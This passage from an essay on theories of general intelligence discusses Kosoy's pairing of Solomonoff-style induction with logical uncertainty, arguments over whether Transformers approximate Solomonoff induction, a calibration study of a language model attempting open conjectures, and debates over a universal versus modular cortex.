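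Under this arrangement, approximating Solomonoff induction also becomes one application of reasoning under logical uncertainty. "The world is a random sample from the Solomonoff prior" is a short hypothesis, and a metacognitive agent can adopt it even though nobody can calculate what it predicts. The agent treats the predictions as uncertain facts about calculations and works out as many as its computing resources allow. A single mechanism could therefore provide both abilities, which is the kind of explanation the 2015 argument lacked.

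Kosoy thinks logical induction leaves out much of what a metacognitive agent needs. It concerns beliefs and not success in reaching goals, and it gives no useful estimate of how fast the beliefs improve. It also learns from a fixed series of theorems, while a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run, and it doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

The agent still needs a set of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for it to find a good plan for each one in a reasonable time. Kosoy calls this a frugal universal prior and suggests several mathematical languages for it, all of them incomplete. In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she reports new publications but says there are still more open problems than researchers ready to work on them. She only speculates that the model applies to people, and specifically to conscious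 reasoning.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Kosoy thinks it plausible that Transformers, the networks behind most language models, already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, the success of language models would support her view that this kind of pattern-finding matters for generality. Several papers have tried to connect Transformers to such priors more precisely.

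Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose hypotheses and collect evidence for and against them. As supporting evidence, they note that neural networks can imitate any program, and that a recurrent network (one that feeds its output back into itself) can do this with as few as 1,058 units. They also cite findings that large random networks contain smaller ones that learn a task well on their own. Training might find and strengthen these smaller networks, much as Solomonoff induction shifts weight to programs that fit the data.

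Being able to imitate a program is different from being able to learn it, though, and the evidence against the hypothesis is about learning. In one study that Young and Witbrock discuss, Transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a small fixed memory, and worse on tasks that need more. Transformers also did badly when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on sequences longer than those in training. Young and Witbrock suggest that one design choice may have caused this, because the networks labelled each symbol with its position and were never trained on labels above 256.

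They therefore also consider a weaker hypothesis, that a Transformer resembles a weighted mixture of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It can check whether a string alternates between A and B, but it can't check whether arbitrarily long strings have equal numbers of As and Bs, because it would eventually run out of states for counting. A mixture of such machines could be useful in many domains and still miss most of what Solomonoff induction can learn.

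Wan and Mei claim to have proved the stronger connection. Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the language model to compress a text. Words that the model predicted confidently get short codes, so better predictions make the compressed text shorter.
2. Treat the compressed text, together with a random seed and the number of steps needed to unpack it, as a program that prints the text and then continues it.
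3. Give each such program a weight of 2^-length, as Solomonoff did, and add up the weights for all seeds.
4. Show that the total is never more than the Solomonoff prior of the text, and that it rises as training improves the model's predictions.

The program doesn't include the model itself, because Wan and Mei build it into the universal machine, where its length doesn't count. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, this leaves 1.6 trillion bits out of the program's length. This choice also allows any forecaster to pass for a Solomonoff inductor. The same four steps would work if the gambler who always thinks that a change is due took the language model's place.

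The total could also stay far below the Solomonoff prior, and the two may then make different predictions. Suppose the prior gives some text a probability of 0.5 and the same text followed by a 0 a probability of 0.05. It then predicts a 0 with a probability of 10%. An approximation might give the same two strings probabilities of 0.01 and 0.009. Both numbers are below the prior's, as the proof requires, but the approximation predicts a 0 with a probability of 90%. Wan and Mei assume, but don't prove, that the two predictions are close.

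They also tested a practical consequence. A model classified texts better when they chose examples for its prompt that it had been unsure about. This fits their theory, but researchers have long chosen training examples this way for the simpler reason that a learner gains little from what it already knows.

Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss an informal argument in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* that doesn't build the model into the machine. It starts by counting the settings of a network's parameters that produce each rule. Suppose that 20 bits determine everything a small network does. A rule that fixes 12 of them leaves 8 free, so 256 settings produce it. A rule that fixes 18 leaves 2 free, so only 4 settings produce it. A random setting is therefore 64 times as likely to produce the simpler rule, which is the same ratio that Solomonoff's weights would give for rules of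 12 and 18 bits.

But training moves from one setting to a slightly better one rather than picking settings at random, and Kaarel and Dmitry object that it can't reach some simple rules this way. Their example is parity. Someone secretly selects some of 50 switches, and a light comes on whenever an odd number of the selected switches are up. Fifty bits describe the selection, so a Solomonoff inductor would learn the rule from a modest number of examples. But any wrong selection, even one that differs by a single switch, predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, so a network that improves step by step gets no signal about which way to move.

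Someone who knows some algebra can solve the puzzle by treating each example as an equation. Dmitry adds that a network with suitable concepts of language and logic could also solve it efficiently. The puzzle supports Kosoy's pairing of pattern-finding with logical uncertainty better than her own comparison with narrow programs does, because here reasoning finds a pattern that gradual fitting misses.

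*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view. Claude Shannon's theory gives short codes to whatever is frequent, while Solomonoff's gives them to whatever a short program can print. A lossy compressor of Shannon's kind also discards detail. In pi, for example, all ten digits are about equally common, so coding them by frequency doesn't shorten them, but a short program can print them.

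Language models could also owe their breadth to their training data. Li and Teng describe a language model as a system that learns how to learn, by training on many tasks at once and using the text in its prompt as memory. An ideal learner of this kind adapts efficiently to any task with positive weight in the training mixture. If the training text includes law, cookery and programming, the model can become competent in all three without a prior that covers every possible program.

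### Language models and open conjectures

Language models don't fit well into Kosoy's contrast between narrow programs and people. They work in many domains, and they can express degrees of belief about mathematics. But in the calibration study, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident across the whole range of its estimates. The model had chosen the conjectures itself, keeping only those it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving.

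| Model's estimate | Conjectures | Average estimate | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model often treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. On the conjecture it gave 90%, it reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

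The estimates were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70, so someone with time for only 17 attempts would have done better by following its ranking than by choosing at random.

So a system can make progress on unsolved mathematical problems even if its estimates of which ones it can solve are badly calibrated. If logical uncertainty is necessary for general intelligence, a rough sense of which problems are more promising may be enough. But the study covers only one model and one field.

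### One way of learning or many special tools?

According to Kosoy's two-module hypothesis, most of the complexity of human intelligence is innate, but a popular view in computational neuroscience is that very little of it is. On this view, the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) runs much the same learning process everywhere, and its regions specialize through experience. The genome supplies the learning process, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits.

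Some of the evidence comes from brains in which a region that normally handles one sense has taken on another. In 2000 the neuroscientists Sharma, Angelucci and Sur described ferrets that had surgery soon after birth to redirect signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they use regions that process vision in sighted people.

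The size of the genome also counts against a detailed innate design. The genome holds 6.2 billion bits, which is less than one bit for every 16,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. But a short set of instructions can produce a complicated structure, so the genome could still specify many different regions without listing their connections.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, defend the opposite view. They see the mind as a large collection of programs that evolved for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. On this view, people can do many things because they have many such programs. This view predicts that the main regions of the cortex will have much the same positions and functions in everyone, and they do. But a uniform learner would also produce this pattern if the eyes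 and ears always sent their signals to the same places, and the ferret experiments suggest that these signals strongly affect what a region does.

If the cortex is a universal learner, a model of general intelligence needs a powerful learning rule, enough varied experience and only a little built-in knowledge. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, it needs many specialised parts and some way of choosing between them. A universal learner in the cortex would also count against Kosoy's hard module, because a short, simple design is much easier for evolution to find.

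The modular view has the most difficulty explaining how people do tasks too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, such as writing code. One answer is that people reuse older abilities. The LessWrong commenter who mentioned wolves noted that mathematicians often say they "see" the structures they study, and suggested that they borrow spatial abilities that evolved for things like leaping between branches. A modular model therefore has to explain how people find the right ability for a problem it didn't evolve to solve.

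In the discussion with Lucius and Dmitry, Kaarel doubts that any single formula for thinking exists. He compares asking for one to asking for the ultimate technology. People think with language, logic, analogies and methods they invented, and they keep adding more. Lucius replies that a mind can be reasonably general before it has any of these advanced methods, and that the basic puzzle is how anything learned from old data applies to new data. The two may be describing different stages, since a wolf also has to apply old experience to new situations, but only people have added writing, algebra and statistics.

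### Is induction enough?

An essay published by Glass Bead argues that general intelligence can't consist of induction alone. One of its arguments uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which an emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two claims predict different colors for emeralds first observed in 2050 or later.

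Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a speaker starts with. An English speaker needs a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it in successful predictions before. In Solomonoff's terms, the two speakers have different universal machines. A model of general intelligence therefore has to explain where its basic concepts come from, and the rule that shorter descriptions get more weight doesn't do this.

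The essay also calls the usual defence of Solomonoff induction circular. The method assumes that some program can compute the source, and the convergence theorem proves the method reliable under the same assumption. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that the world is simple. It matters less for the claim about people, who might predict well because their surroundings happen to contain many short patterns.

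Another argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The essay claims that a purely inductive machine could therefore never fully understand itself, and that combining induction with deduction and abduction (proposing explanations) would avoid the problem. But Gödel's theorem applies in the same way to a computer program that combines all three, and so does Putnam's argument against computable predictors, which the essay also uses.

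The essay's better point is that an intelligent agent has to decide when compression is useful and which of its concepts to apply. Kosoy's metacognitive agent could learn some of this by observing which calculations prove useful, and her argument never relied on induction alone. The essay is therefore strongest as an objection to the view that prediction alone is enough for general intelligence.

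An experiment with language models could test Kosoy's claim that the second ability, reasoning about unfinished calculations, matters too. Researchers could train two models on the same text and let only one of them write out intermediate steps and run small programs before answering. They could then compare the two on tasks from many unrelated fields, giving both the same total computation. If the extra freedom helped only with mathematics and code, the ability would look like a specialised skill. If it also helped the model learn unfamiliar games, plan journeys and diagnose faults in machines, that would be evidence that the ability contributes to generality.
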